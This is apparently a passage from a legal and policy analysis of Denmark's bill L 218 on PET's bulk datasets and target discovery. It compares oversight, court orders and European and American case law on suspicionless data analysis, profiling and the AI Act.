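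A target search could supply the first lead in such a case, and the feedback described above could supply much of the other material. By the time PET asked for measures against the woman in Odense, her file might hold two years of comments, a diagnosis, a caseworker's note and several officers' assessments, all collected because of one hit. If a court ordered her to see a psychiatrist, the treatment would add another entry to the register that helped produce the hit.

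### What a flagged person could do

A Dane has no right to see what PET, Denmark's security and intelligence service, holds about her. But she can ask Tilsynet med Efterretningstjenesterne, the Danish Intelligence Oversight Board, to examine whether PET is wrongly processing data about her. The board searches PET's systems for such data and checks what it finds against the rules, and PET must delete anything it should not have. The board then tells her only that PET is not handling her data unlawfully. It gives the same answer whether PET had no file on her, had a lawful one or has just deleted an unlawful one.

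This already works imperfectly, because neither PET nor the board can effectively search some of PET's systems, such as those holding sound recordings or pictures. L 218 would have given the board the same search tools as PET, but would not have required PET to develop new ones just to answer individuals.

The scheme would not have covered the large datasets, so as long as the woman in Odense was only an entry in them, she could not have asked anyone to correct her data. She also could not have adjusted her behaviour, because, as Dataetisk Råd observed, citizens would not know which criteria made someone relevant to PET.

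Justitsministeriet argued that checking a dataset on request would require staff at PET and the board to read individual entries, which the separate environment is meant to prevent. This is a fair point about social media. To find out whether a dataset contained a person's comments, staff would first have to work out which accounts were theirs, and so identify them online in order to protect their privacy. The argument is much weaker for registers, because a computer could look up the person's identity number and report whether the dataset contained a record, without showing the record to anyone. The person whose privacy the ministry wanted to protect would also have asked for the check.

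After a hit, the ordinary rules would apply to the flagged person's case. She could go to the board if she thought to, but nobody would tell her that anything had changed. If she never asked, she would depend on the board's own inspections.

For those inspections, the board can demand any material it needs from PET and enter its premises without a court order. Under L 218, it would have checked whether each dataset from another authority met the conditions in the act and the notes, including the requirement of especially weighty reasons for health data. If PET set up direct electronic access to a register, it would have had to notify the board, which could also have questioned the authority that ran the register. The board used to supervise only PET's handling of data. Since January 2025, under a reform that Folketinget passed in 2024, it has also supervised whether PET's operational work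 follows the rules and guidelines.

The board's power to give orders is more limited. Outside individual requests it normally issues opinions, and if PET declines to follow one, the justice minister decides. L 218 would therefore have removed the large datasets from the individual request procedure, where the board's findings bind PET most directly. In 2022 the Danish human rights institute, Institut for Menneskerettigheder, had asked for the board to get much stronger powers, including the right to summon people to testify and fines or prison for those who refuse to cooperate.

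Inspections also catch some errors more easily than others. An inspector could see from PET's request that it had copied too many health records. To discover that PET had linked a stranger's comments to the woman in Odense, he would have to come across her case and then find out whether the account was hers, which she could have told him immediately.

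## Whether court orders limit the database

When critics called L 218 mass surveillance, the government pointed to court orders, because a judge can refuse permission beforehand. The Danish Intelligence Oversight Board checks PET's work afterwards, and people would rarely know they had been flagged.

In its walkthrough of the bill, Justitsministeriet stated that the bill would not change when PET needs a court order, so PET could not use the new rules to collect information that now requires one, such as people's private messages. The datasets would contain only kinds of information that PET can already get directly. The ministry also pointed out that the requirement of reasonable suspicion, which critics said L 218 abolished, is in the Administration of Justice Act (*retsplejeloven*), which governs phone taps, rather than in the PET Act.

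Section 72 of the Danish constitution requires a court order for searching a home, examining letters and other papers, and breaking the secrecy of post and telephone, unless a statute makes an exception. It does not mention records that a hospital or tax office keeps about someone.

### Seven steps, two court orders

The table follows a dataset from collection to the point where PET reads someone's messages. The section numbers refer to the PET Act as L 218 would have amended it.

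| Step | Court order? | What PET would need |
|---|---|---|
| Copying public data, including data it buys | No | The dataset as a whole can have importance for PET's tasks (§ 10 c) |
| Copying register data | No | The dataset as a whole must be assumed to have importance; the authority must hand it over (§§ 4 and 10 c) |
| Joining datasets | No | Possible importance, and no specific person as the aim (§ 10 d) |
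| Analysing them for targets | No | The same (§ 10 d) |
| Searching for a named person | No | The ordinary rules of the PET Act (§ 10 f) |
| Asking FE to search its raw intercepted data about someone in Denmark | Yes, though PET may act first in urgent cases | Importance for preventing or investigating terrorism or crimes against the state, and proportionality (§ 4 a) |
| Reading private messages by tapping or seizing them | Yes, as now | The conditions in the Administration of Justice Act |

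For the first two steps, PET itself decides whether a dataset meets the thresholds. The closest thing to prior permission in current law is approval within PET. Its chief or head of legal affairs must approve any request to an authority for data on a group of people PET has not identified, such as everyone who contacted an office before a certain date.

No rule specifically covers the third step. Like target discovery, it falls under the open-ended list of operations in section 10 d, and no judge would be involved in either.

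PET would not need a court order to search for a named person, even though it has already singled that person out. The ministry says the search would follow the same rules as looking a person up on the internet or asking another authority about her, and neither requires a court order today. The search only has to be relevant enough to PET's work, so PET could look up the woman in Odense across every dataset it held without asking anyone outside the service.

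The dataset chapter gives a court one task. If PET notices that a dataset from FE, the foreign intelligence service, contains bulk-intercepted material that could reveal a journalist's source, it must delete the material or ask a court whether it may keep using it. In urgent cases it may keep using the material while it asks. The bill has no similar rule for medical confidentiality, even for a dataset made up of diagnoses.

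The claim that L 218 does not change the need for court orders is therefore nearly correct, but it covers only the last two steps, in which PET obtains protected communications. It does not cover copying, joining and searching everything else, which is how the database would produce a name. Someone who hears that PET still needs a court order could easily believe that a judge must give approval before a PET analyst can see her medical record, but L 218 would not require this.

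### The same information by another route

Even for protected information, whether PET needs a court order depends on the source. PET needs one to get location data from a telephone company but not from a broker, although both sets of data may show the same journeys.

Private messages raise the same problem, because the ministry counts leaked data as public. If a hacker published a dating site's messages, PET could apparently copy them. The bill's assurance about private messages would therefore protect people only until their messages were leaked.

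Another possible route is the processed collections about people abroad that PET could receive from FE. The rule on journalists' sources shows that the ministry expected some of these to contain material from bulk interception. A few would presumably include messages to or from people in Denmark. PET would need a court order to have FE search its raw data for such a message, but the ordinary rules would apply if PET searched for it in a dataset FE had already passed on.

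These routes would probably supply a small part of the database. They matter because the ministry gave private messages as its main example of what PET could not reach.

### Searching FE's raw data

FE collects communications in bulk, and the raw data inevitably include some from people in Denmark. Before 2018, FE and PET could share this material under the ordinary rules for exchanging information, without a court order. After the law on FE changed, the oversight board questioned the practice, and PET agreed to obtain a court order before asking FE to search for people who live or are staying in Denmark.

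L 218 would have written this practice into the act and strengthened it by requiring a court order for any search that could reveal journalists' sources, even when the people concerned were foreigners abroad. Justitsministeriet cited the orders for FE searches and the protection of sources when it answered criticism of the draft.

But L 218 would also have changed what a judge has to find. PET now applies for court orders under the Administration of Justice Act, which normally allows interception of communications only if there is a suspect, the offence is serious, and the measure is of decisive importance to the investigation. Under section 4 a, the judge would check only that the search must be assumed to matter for PET's work on terrorism and crimes against the state, and that it is proportionate. The bill would have kept the requirement for a court order, but if the courts now apply the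 interception rules to these searches, it would have made an order easier to get.

In urgent cases PET could ask FE to search immediately and go to court within 24 hours. If the judge then found that PET should not have asked, the court would notify the Ministry of Justice. The section does not require PET to delete what the search returned.

The procedure has some strengths. The order must state the persons or search criteria and the specific circumstances that justify the search. The court sits behind closed doors, but it appoints a lawyer for the person concerned. The lawyer can see the material and object, but cannot speak to the client. PET also may not ask about someone's contact with people whom the law bars from testifying, which generally includes priests, doctors and lawyers.

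The protection for doctors means no judge could let PET search FE's raw data for the Odense woman's messages to her psychiatrist. Oddly, PET would need no court order to copy the diagnosis that the psychiatrist entered in the register.

IT-Politisk Forening (2025), a Danish digital-rights association, objects that PET should not have this access at all, because it is a police authority as well as an intelligence service. When the European Court of Human Rights accepted bulk interception in Sweden and Britain, it gave weight to the fact that the material would not later be used as evidence in criminal cases. The association finds no such guarantee in the Danish law on FE.

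The current FE bill, L 72, would have an independent body authorise bulk interception in advance, so the government evidently considers prior approval of bulk collection possible. A new complaints body could also order FE to stop unlawful processing and delete information, according to Teige. A 2025 draft that IT-Politisk Forening commented on required FE to tell the approving board the purpose of the interception and which carriers, routes or media it would cover. PET could have described a proposed dataset to a similar board in much the same way.

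The comparison is imperfect because intercepted messages are more sensitive than most public posts. But it is harder to see why intercepting foreign traffic needs independent approval when police use of a Danish health register doesn't.

### Two proposals for a judge

The Danish Institute for Human Rights proposed requiring PET to get prior permission to search the datasets for named people. This would involve an outsider at the fifth step, when PET's interest in an individual becomes clear and there are concrete facts to assess. It would also create a record outside PET of whom the service had searched for.

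The government could object that it would be inconsistent to require PET to get permission to look the woman up in its copy of a register, but not to write to the authority that keeps the original. The two differ because a search of the copy would run across all the joined datasets at once and leave no trace with the authority, while a single request to a hospital reaches only that hospital's records and leaves a trace there.

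A more serious weakness is that the proposal would not cover target discovery, in which PET searches by description. An analyst in a hurry would have a reason to describe a person instead of naming her. The proposal would need a second rule, such as treating any query that returns only a few people as a search for named persons.

The other proposal came from a private citizen, Jørgen Larsen, who sent parliament's legal affairs committee a complete alternative bill on 9 September 2025. He wanted the PET legislation to respect the constitution's separation of powers. According to Justitsministeriet's summary, artificial intelligence would screen the open internet, and PET would need a court order to access information such as the risk patterns the AI identified.

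Under Larsen's version, the software could find a pattern, but officers could not see the result until a court gave permission. This covers the step the other proposal misses. It still allows suspicionless screening, so the software would process everyone's posts. As summarised, the screening covers the open internet, so it is unclear whether PET could use registers at all.

In his reply of 24 September, Hummelgaard promised to consider adjusting L 218 and to discuss the changes with the parties, but he did not argue for or against requiring a court order before PET opens a result.

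### Can a hit be grounds for suspicion?

Suppose PET asks Larsen's judge to let it open a pattern that fits eleven people. PET has not looked at any of them, so it can tell the judge only that they fit the pattern. The judge has to decide whether that is enough to grant the request.

Police already treat some database hits as grounds for suspicion. When they find blood at a murder scene and run the DNA profile against a register, the person who matches becomes a suspect, even if nobody had thought of him before. That is reasonable because a full profile almost never matches a stranger by accident, and the match ties him to a particular crime. But on the figures that Adam Diderichsen gave parliament, fewer than one in a hundred hits from target discovery would be right, and the hit on the woman in Odense shows only that she fits a type of person, without linking her to a particular crime.

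Some lawyers and philosophers think the second difference would matter even if the software were excellent. In a well-known thought experiment, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and no evidence shows which one took no part. Each prisoner is 99 per cent likely to be guilty, yet most people would not convict any of them on that figure alone, because it applies equally to the innocent man. But this is an argument about conviction, and suspicion has always been a matter of probability. Hardly anyone would object to the police questioning all 100 prisoners, and a tip from an informant who is right half the time is enough to start an inquiry.

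A database hit could probably amount to reasonable suspicion by itself if it were precise enough and pointed to something concrete. The ministry's example of parcels sent to an address that a hostile service uses comes close to meeting that standard, but a psychiatric diagnosis combined with angry comments does not. Danish law sets no numerical threshold for reasonable suspicion, so each judge would have to decide how precise a hit must be.

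American judges have dealt with this question more often. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), the Supreme Court let a deputy stop a truck because a database showed that its owner had lost his licence. The deputy did not know who was driving, but the Court accepted the common-sense inference that owners usually drive their own cars. Justice Elena Kagan agreed but added that a driver could challenge such a stop by asking how often the officer's similar stops had turned out right. The inference in *Glover* relied on an obvious link between one fact and one offence, whereas there is no comparable common-sense basis for deciding which combination of register entries and online comments marks a future attacker.

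### What the judge would be told

A judge can ask about error rates, but L 218 would not have required PET to provide them. A judge told only that the software does not flag 99 per cent of innocent people could, like an officer, mistake that figure for the chance that a hit is correct.

Courts do not always insist on such figures. Florida's highest court had required police to produce records of how often a drug-sniffing dog had been wrong in the field, but in *Florida v. Harris* (2013) the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected that as a fixed requirement. It considered controlled tests better evidence of reliability, because a dog that seems to be wrong on the street may have smelled drugs that had recently been removed. A defendant could still question the dog's training. The reliability of PET's software would be harder to show than the dog's under either approach, because Denmark has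 too few known terrorists for a controlled test.

Judges also depend on the agency for the facts. In December 2019 the US Justice Department's inspector general reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. Judges had approved all four. The inspector general then examined 25 other FBI applications and found apparent errors or unsupported facts in every one, an average of about 20 each, which judges had not caught either. The department later judged nearly all of these immaterial, so the Page case may have been unusual.

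Timing makes this worse in Denmark because the existing court orders come late. By the time PET wants to tap a phone, it may already have a thick file on the woman. The search that first flagged her might get one line in the application or be left out. The judge would be assessing the evidence gathered because of the hit and would have no particular reason to ask about the hit itself.

### How often judges refuse

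The longest public record comes from the American Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret to rule on requests for national security surveillance. Critics have called the court a rubber stamp. From 1979 to 2012 it received almost 34,000 applications for surveillance and searches and refused about a dozen, or one in 2,800.

That figure is misleading because it counted only final applications. Government lawyers could withdraw or rewrite a request when the court's staff raised doubts, and the original request was then not counted as a refusal. In 2013 the court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton, reported that 24.4 per cent of matters over a three-month period had changed substantially after the court intervened. Later statistics include these changes. Of the 1,614 applications the court dealt with in 2017, it modified 391, refused 50 in part and refused 26 (1.6 per cent)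 outright. Together these made up 29 per cent of applications.

Few refusals may also mean that an agency brings only strong cases because it knows a judge will read them. This deterrent effect is probably the main benefit of a court order, and no statistic measures it. It works best when the agency can tell a strong case from a weak one, which PET could not do with a hit it had not examined.

Refusals at the American rate would do little to improve a list of hits. Suppose PET brought 1,000 hits to court at the precision in Diderichsen's example, so that nine were real targets. A judge who refused 1.6 per cent would turn away 16 people and leave 984. For even one in five of those remaining to be a real target, the judge would have to refuse about 955 people without refusing any of the nine. No court has a record remotely like that, and a judge with only the software's output would have no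 basis for such refusals.

A judge could play a more useful role earlier by approving the search instead of the people. Danish courts already do this with data from telephone masts. Under the rules on extended telecommunications data, the police can learn which phones were in use in an area around the time of a crime, and almost all of those phones belong to innocent people. The police need a court order, and the crime must be one that has endangered, or could endanger, lives or important public interests. Section 4 a of L 218 also contemplated orders that specify search criteria instead of names.

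Such an order for target discovery could state the description, the datasets, the reason for believing that a threat exists, and the maximum number of people the search may return. PET would have to go back to the court if the search returned more. The search in the gaming-platform example would easily qualify, since an adviser had reported talk of an attack. A general search for potential offenders across health and social-service data would not, because PET would have no event or warning to cite. Requiring these orders would therefore prevent PET from running searches that start without an event or warning, which have the highest error rates.

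### British warrants for datasets

Under the United Kingdom's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, MI5, MI6 and GCHQ need a warrant to keep or examine a bulk personal dataset, the British counterpart of the Danish large dataset. A minister issues the warrant, and a judicial commissioner, who is or has been a senior judge, must approve it before it takes effect. The commissioner reviews whether the minister was entitled to find the warrant necessary and proportionate, using the same principles as a court reviewing a government decision.

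A class warrant can cover a whole type of dataset, but not one that includes health records. For datasets with health records, an agency needs a specific warrant, which the minister may issue only in "exceptional and compelling circumstances". That phrase resembles the Danish "especially weighty" reasons, but the British condition is in the statute and a judge reviews how the minister applied it.

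The lighter rules of 2024 for datasets with little or no expectation of privacy let the agency's head, or someone acting for the head, authorise keeping a dataset. A commissioner must approve the authorisation unless the dataset belongs to a category that a commissioner has already approved, in which case no judge reviews that dataset. The agencies must consider, among other things, the nature of the data, how far the people concerned made the data public or agreed to their publication, and how widely known the data already are. Parliament also extended ordinary dataset warrants from six months to twelve.

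L 218 would have treated both the Odense woman's public comments and therapy notes that a hacker had put online as public data. Her comments might well qualify for the lighter rules, since she posted them for anyone to read, but the therapy notes should not, because the patients didn't publish them or agree to their publication.

British judges approve the dataset and the purposes for which the agency may examine it. They do not generally approve each search or see whose names it returns. An officer has to consider each search necessary and proportionate, and other staff and inspectors can check this later. The warrant therefore limits what the agencies hold, but does little to stop a search of a lawful dataset from returning an innocent person's name.

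How well court orders limit the database also depends on the agency's candour. In 2019 Adrian Fulford, the judge who then headed the commissioners, concluded that MI5 had handled data obtained under warrants unlawfully, and that what it had told the commissioners about its safeguards was inconsistent with what it had long known. In 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the agencies, held that MI5's failings had gone on for years while ministers kept signing warrants. A Danish court approving datasets would face the same risk, though it could refuse later ones.

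The British dataset warrants do not cover police forces. Bedfordshire Police did not need a judicial commissioner's approval to combine health information and political opinions in Nectar, because the force already held the records. PET is both a police body and a security service, so neither the British rules for police nor those for security services fit it exactly.

### American warrants and bought data

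The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, and police normally need a warrant based on probable cause. For decades the amendment gave little protection to records held by companies. In *United States v. Miller* (1976) and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) the Supreme Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank records or the telephone numbers they dial, because they give this information to a third party.

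*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited that doctrine. The FBI had obtained 127 days of location records for a robbery suspect, Timothy Carpenter, from his phone companies. The records contained 12,898 location points, about a hundred a day. A judge had approved the request, but under a statute that requires less than probable cause. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that getting at least seven days of such records is a search and generally requires a warrant. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that people do not really choose to share their location with a phone company, and that the record as a whole reveals their family, political and religious ties.

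The Court's reasoning about the whole record in Carpenter conflicts with the Danish ministry's argument that storing data PET can already reach item by item adds no greater interference. Each of Carpenter's 12,898 location points was trivial, and the company had collected them lawfully, but the Court treated obtaining them as a search because of what they showed together. However, Roberts called the decision narrow and expressly left aside collection techniques involving foreign affairs and national security, so American intelligence agencies could read it as not concerning them.

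In 2021, a federal appeals court applied *Carpenter* to a database of people's movements. Baltimore had hired a company to photograph about 90 per cent of the city from aircraft during the day and keep the pictures for 45 days, so that the police could follow people, who appeared as dots, to and from crime scenes. The court held by eight votes to seven that the police needed a warrant to use the data, even though the people photographed had been in public.

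Agencies can avoid much of the need for court orders by buying data. In a 2021 memo to Senator Ron Wyden, the Defense Intelligence Agency said it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for commercially available data. It bought phone location data and had internally approved staff searches of the American part five times in two and a half years. The argument is that a company that sells data willingly has not been forced to disclose it. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act to stop such purchases without a court order, but the Senate never voted on it. PET's position on data brokers would have been much the same as the Defense Intelligence Agency's, with an oversight board to inspect the purchases afterwards.

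Police also query their own databases, and those of other agencies, without a warrant, as the deputy in *Glover* did from his car. L 218 would, however, have been stricter than American practice on searches of bulk intercepted data. The National Security Agency collects communications from foreigners abroad, and the FBI can search them for messages involving Americans. An amendment to require a warrant for these searches failed in the House in April 2024 in a 212–212 tie. Later that year, a federal judge in New York held that such searches of Agron Hasbajrami's messages had violated the Fourth Amendment, but declined to suppress the evidence.

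*Chatrie v. United States* is the closest case on whether a judge filters the hits. In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a "geofence" warrant requiring Google to find phones that had been within 150 metres of the credit union around that time. Google returned 19 devices without names. The detective asked for more data on all 19, but a Google employee persuaded him to narrow the list. He chose nine, then asked for the names of three account holders, one of whom was Okello Chatrie.

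The warrant covered the whole process, so the detective went from 19 devices to three names without returning to the judge. A company employee did the filtering that a court might have done. The trial judge found that the police did not have probable cause to search everyone in the circle, but admitted the evidence because they had acted in good faith. The federal appeals court for the region upheld the result in 2025, and in January 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether carrying out the warrant had violated the Fourth Amendment. Another appeals court held in 2024 that geofence warrants are unconstitutional by their nature, because Google has to search the accounts of all 592 million users to find the few who were nearby.

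In *Chatrie*, the police forced a company to search its data, so the case does not address data the police buy. It does show how a better order could work. A judge could approve the search, review the anonymous results, and separately approve the release of names, roughly as Larsen proposed for PET. The police in Virginia were also investigating a crime with a known place and time, which target discovery lacks, yet 18 of the 19 devices apparently belonged to people who had nothing to do with the crime.

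## What the law says about analysis without suspicion

A court order permits one measure in one case. European courts have also ruled on when police may use software to analyse the records of people they have no reason to suspect. None of these rulings concerned PET and only some bind Denmark, but a Danish judge assessing a database like the one in L 218 would probably consider them all.

### Germany and the need for a danger

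In October 2001 a local court in Düsseldorf ordered universities, registration offices and the central register of foreigners to hand over data for the German search for sleepers, which found none. A Moroccan student appealed. The state's police law allowed such a search only if there was a present danger. The appeal courts held that there was one, reasoning that another attack would do so much harm that even a remote possibility of it was enough.

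The Federal Constitutional Court overturned these decisions in April 2006. It left the police law in force, but held that police may run a preventive search of this kind only when there is a concrete danger to the state's existence or security, or to someone's life, limb or liberty. Neither the general threat since September 2001 nor tension abroad met that test. The police need facts suggesting that somebody is preparing an attack. A concrete danger can last for years, so evidence of a particular hidden cell might have been enough.

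The court's reasoning focused on the effects on the people searched. The search covered a great many people who had done nothing to attract it, took place without their knowledge, and exposed those who matched to further investigation. Sorting people by religion could also stigmatise everyone of that faith. Judge Evelyn Haas dissented, arguing that the search barely affected each person and that the majority's threshold would be met too late to stop people who relied on looking harmless. Because a sleeper by definition gives the police no facts to go on, the ruling largely prevents them from searching for sleepers whose existence they merely fear.

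In December 2018, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on Bavarian police cameras that compared number plates with a list of wanted vehicles and deleted every plate that did not match. The court held that the system interfered with the rights of all the drivers, including those whose plates the computer deleted at once without anyone reading them, because the police had checked each of them. It had taken the opposite view ten years earlier.

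The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023) concerned software of the kind PET has bought. Hesse had acquired Palantir's Gotham platform in 2017 and named it hessenDATA. It combined three police databases with data from phone taps, seized phones and police messages. Some 2,099 people had access, and they used it in about 14,000 cases a year. Hesse justified the software partly by the fact that police in different states had separately investigated a series of murders by the neo-Nazi group NSU and failed to connect them.

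A 2018 state law let officers use the platform to avert a danger or as a precaution against possible serious crimes. Precaution accounted for 12,000 of the 14,000 cases. Hamburg had passed a nearly identical law but never used it. The court found the precautionary power unconstitutional in both states because it had no adequate threshold.

The judges held that analysing data the police already have is a new interference with the rights of everyone whose data the software processes, since joining records can reveal things that no single record did. How serious the interference is depends mainly on which data the software may use and what it may do with them. A serious interference is allowed only if there is at least a "sufficiently identifiable danger" to a particularly weighty interest, such as life or the security of the state. Lawmakers may drop that threshold only if they limit the data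 and the methods so narrowly that the interference becomes much milder. They must set the basic limits themselves, and police rules that fill in the details must be published.

An identifiable danger is a looser test than the concrete danger required in 2006. Police must have facts pointing to a particular kind of event and to people who may be involved, but they need not know when or where an attack will happen. PET's example of boys using a gaming platform to discuss an attack would probably meet this test, while a search of Funen for people with a psychosis diagnosis and many hostile comments would not.

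Until Hesse passed a new law, the court let the police continue their analysis only if specific facts suggested that someone had already committed a particularly serious crime and that similar crimes would follow. The police had to explain this in writing each time, and they could not use data from phone taps, informants or similarly intrusive sources. These conditions would allow analysis in a murder series like the NSU's, but not a search for a first-time attacker.

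The court did not decide which safeguards self-learning software needs, because the complainants had not argued some of their points in enough detail. It did say that such software can make an interference with rights especially serious. The court also did not review the power to use data analysis to avert a danger.

German law sets lower thresholds for intelligence services than for police, largely because intelligence services cannot arrest or search anyone. PET could argue that the lower thresholds should apply to it because it also works before there is a danger, but PET is part of the police. Even for intelligence purposes, the court's 2020 decision on a counter-terrorism database shared by German police and intelligence services allowed data mining only if a case required it to shed light on a particular activity or group. L 218 contained no such condition.

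### What the German states did next

Both sides treated the 2023 judgment as a success. The civil-liberties organisation GFF, which brought the Hesse complaint with three other groups, got the precautionary power struck down. Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, stressed that the court allowed automated analysis in principle. *Herrmann* (2023), a report in the trade publication Euro Security from the day of the judgment, records his promise of a legal basis for Bavaria's own system, VeRA.

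Hesse rewrote its law that summer. Bavaria's rules took effect in August 2024, and Baden-Württemberg passed its own in November 2025. A federal bill to give the BKA and the federal police similar tools failed in the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, in October 2024, but the coalition that took office in 2025 revived the plan. GFF challenged North Rhine-Westphalia's law in 2022 and Bavaria's in July 2025, and both complaints were still pending at the end of 2025. GFF argues that the Bavarian software's analysis can include people who have only reported or witnessed a crime.

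In Germany, the debate has moved from whether police may join their databases to how narrow the law must be. All these platforms run mainly on data the police collected in their own work. hessenDATA had no direct connection to social networks, and posts could enter it only after a court order. L 218 required no court order for public posts and would have added non-police registers.

### The EU court on passenger data

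A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged Belgium's law on passenger name records, and the Belgian constitutional court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the underlying directive was valid. In June 2022 the EU court upheld the directive, but only by interpreting it much more narrowly than many governments had.

The directive calls its screening patterns "pre-determined criteria". The court held that this phrase rules out self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight given to each, without human intervention or review. It also reasoned that if nobody can understand why a program flagged a passenger, staff cannot properly review the result and the passenger cannot properly contest it in court.

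It is unclear how much current software this excludes. A language model that its maker has stopped training does not change its own criteria, so it might pass the first test. But nobody can fully explain its choices, which was the court's second concern. A strict reading would exclude almost every modern model, while a lenient one would exclude only those that keep learning while in use.

The criteria must also target people who might reasonably be suspected of terrorism or serious crime, may not discriminate even indirectly, and must take account of circumstances in a passenger's favour as well as those against. Staff must review each match individually, using objective standards, and if they disagree with the software, their conclusion prevails. The court knew that most automatic matches had turned out to be wrong, and it made human review a condition for the system's legality, whereas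 L 218's notes described it as good practice.

Denmark does not take part in the directive because it has an opt-out from EU justice and police law. The ruling is therefore mainly useful as a list of what a supranational court thought necessary for software that screens innocent people.

### Strasbourg on bulk interception

The European Convention on Human Rights binds PET, and Denmark made it part of Danish law in 1992. Article 8 protects private life. A state may interfere with it only on a clear legal basis and only as far as necessary in a democratic society, for instance to protect national security.

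In May 2021 the European Court of Human Rights decided two cases on bulk interception. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom*, campaign groups and journalists had complained after Edward Snowden disclosed how GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked. In *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*, a public-interest law firm had complained about the Swedish equivalent. The applicants in both cases did not have to prove that anyone had read their messages.

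The court accepted bulk interception in principle, though Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, in a separate opinion, thought this was a historic mistake. The majority required "end-to-end safeguards" because the interference with privacy grows from collecting the data, to searching it with selectors such as an email address, to having an analyst read the material and storing or sharing the result. The intelligence service must assess whether each stage is necessary and proportionate. A body independent of the government must approve the operation at the outset, when its purpose and scope are defined. Other independent bodies must supervise it and be able to review it afterwards.

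Britain failed because a minister rather than an independent body had approved the warrants, the applications had not specified the types of selector, and selectors linked to a known person had needed no prior internal approval. Sweden had a court that approved interception in advance, but it failed on other points, including the lack of an effective review afterwards and of a duty to consider people's privacy before sending material to foreign partners.

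The Danish government took these judgments into account in regulating its foreign intelligence service (FE). Teige attributes the safeguards in L 72, the current bill on FE, to the judgments. These safeguards include independent approval in advance. The main legal dispute about L 218 is whether the judgments also apply to PET's datasets.

### The Dutch fraud system

SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, was a Dutch government system for finding people who might be cheating on benefits, taxes or labour rules. A 2014 law allowed it to join seventeen categories of data, including work, taxes, benefits, housing, debts and health insurance. Public bodies used it on particular neighbourhoods, mostly poor ones. An agency joined the records under coded names and ran them through a risk model. It then decoded only the records the model flagged, which went to a ministry's analysts for a second check.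 The result was a list of people worth investigating.

Human rights groups, a trade union and two well-known writers sued the state. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law violated Article 8. The court agreed that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that governments may use new technology for it, but said a state that does so has a special responsibility to strike the right balance.

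The state refused to reveal the model, its indicators or its thresholds because it feared people would adapt their behaviour. It told the court that SyRI was simple and did not learn by itself. The judges said they could not check this. They also could not tell whether the model flagged people for being poor or having an immigrant background, and the people it flagged were not notified. The state did not appeal.

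SyRI had several protections that L 218 lacked. The law listed the permitted categories of data, the system decoded only hits, and people could ask whether they were in a register of risk reports. PET has better reasons for secrecy, since spies adapt more skilfully than benefit claimants and can do more harm, and a court would allow for that. But the need to keep the model from the public does not justify using it without an independent check first, which a Danish judge could have carried out behind closed doors.

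### The AI Act and the word "solely"

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned using AI systems to assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or on their personality traits and characteristics. Its preamble gives nationality, place of residence, debts and type of car as examples of such characteristics. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

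"Solely" refers to what the prediction rests on, so having an officer make the final decision would not make a forbidden profile lawful. But the wording leaves a wide range of systems that neither the ban nor the exception clearly covers. Chicago's first list used arrests, which are facts but were often not linked to the shooting it tried to predict, so lawyers could argue either way about such a system. A comment that threatens a named politician may itself be a crime and so a verifiable fact. The Odense woman's comments on arms exports are lawful opinions, and a prediction from those and her diagnosis would rest solely on profiling.

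The ban also covers only AI, and the Act's definition of AI requires a system that infers something from its input. A database query with rules that a person wrote, like the German search of 2001, normally falls outside that definition. PET could therefore avoid the ban by using this cruder method. If a language model first classified the comments as hostile, the definition would cover that part.

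PET is probably exempt in any case, for two reasons. The first is that the Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whichever body uses them. According to the Act's preamble, however, a system made for national security comes within its scope if someone also uses it for law enforcement. PET helps the ordinary police, and L 218 would have let it use the datasets for all its tasks, so this exemption alone would leave its position uncertain.

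The second reason is Denmark's opt-out. According to the preamble, Denmark is not bound by the ban on police and criminal justice authorities using individual crime prediction. So even an ordinary Danish police district could apparently use a system that would be illegal in Sweden or Germany. The ban on selling such systems still seems to apply in Denmark. It would affect companies that supply the police, but not a company that sold PET a system purely for national security.

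### The ministry's case for L 218

| Source | What it requires | Does it bind PET? | L 218 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Constitutional Court, 2023 | An identifiable danger, or narrow limits on data and methods | No | Neither |
| EU court, passenger data | Fixed criteria, no self-learning systems, individual review | No | Critical review expected, nothing on criteria or systems |
| Strasbourg, bulk interception | Independent approval first, checks at every stage, review afterwards | The Convention does; whether this test applies is disputed | Oversight afterwards only |
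| The Hague, SyRI | A risk model that outsiders can check | No, but it applies the same Convention | No requirement |
| AI Act | No crime prediction solely from profiling | Probably not | Not mentioned |

Justitsministeriet assessed L 218 under the Convention in chapter 4 of the notes to the bill. It accepted that PET's processing would interfere with the private life of the people in the datasets, and that an authority can do so even by systematically collecting public information. It argued that the interference was necessary given the terrorist threat, and that states have wide discretion in choosing how to protect national security.

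It cited *Leander v. Sweden* (1987) for that discretion. Torsten Leander, a carpenter, had lost a job at a naval museum because of a secret police file, and the European Court of Human Rights found no violation. The ruling is a good precedent for the ministry, but the case is an awkward example because ten years later the Swedish government conceded that it had never had grounds to regard him as a security risk and paid him 400,000 kronor.

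The ministry pointed to four safeguards. Most of the data protection rules in the PET Act would apply to the datasets. PET would normally delete the datasets after five years. It could direct a search at a particular person only under the ordinary rules. The oversight board could check everything.

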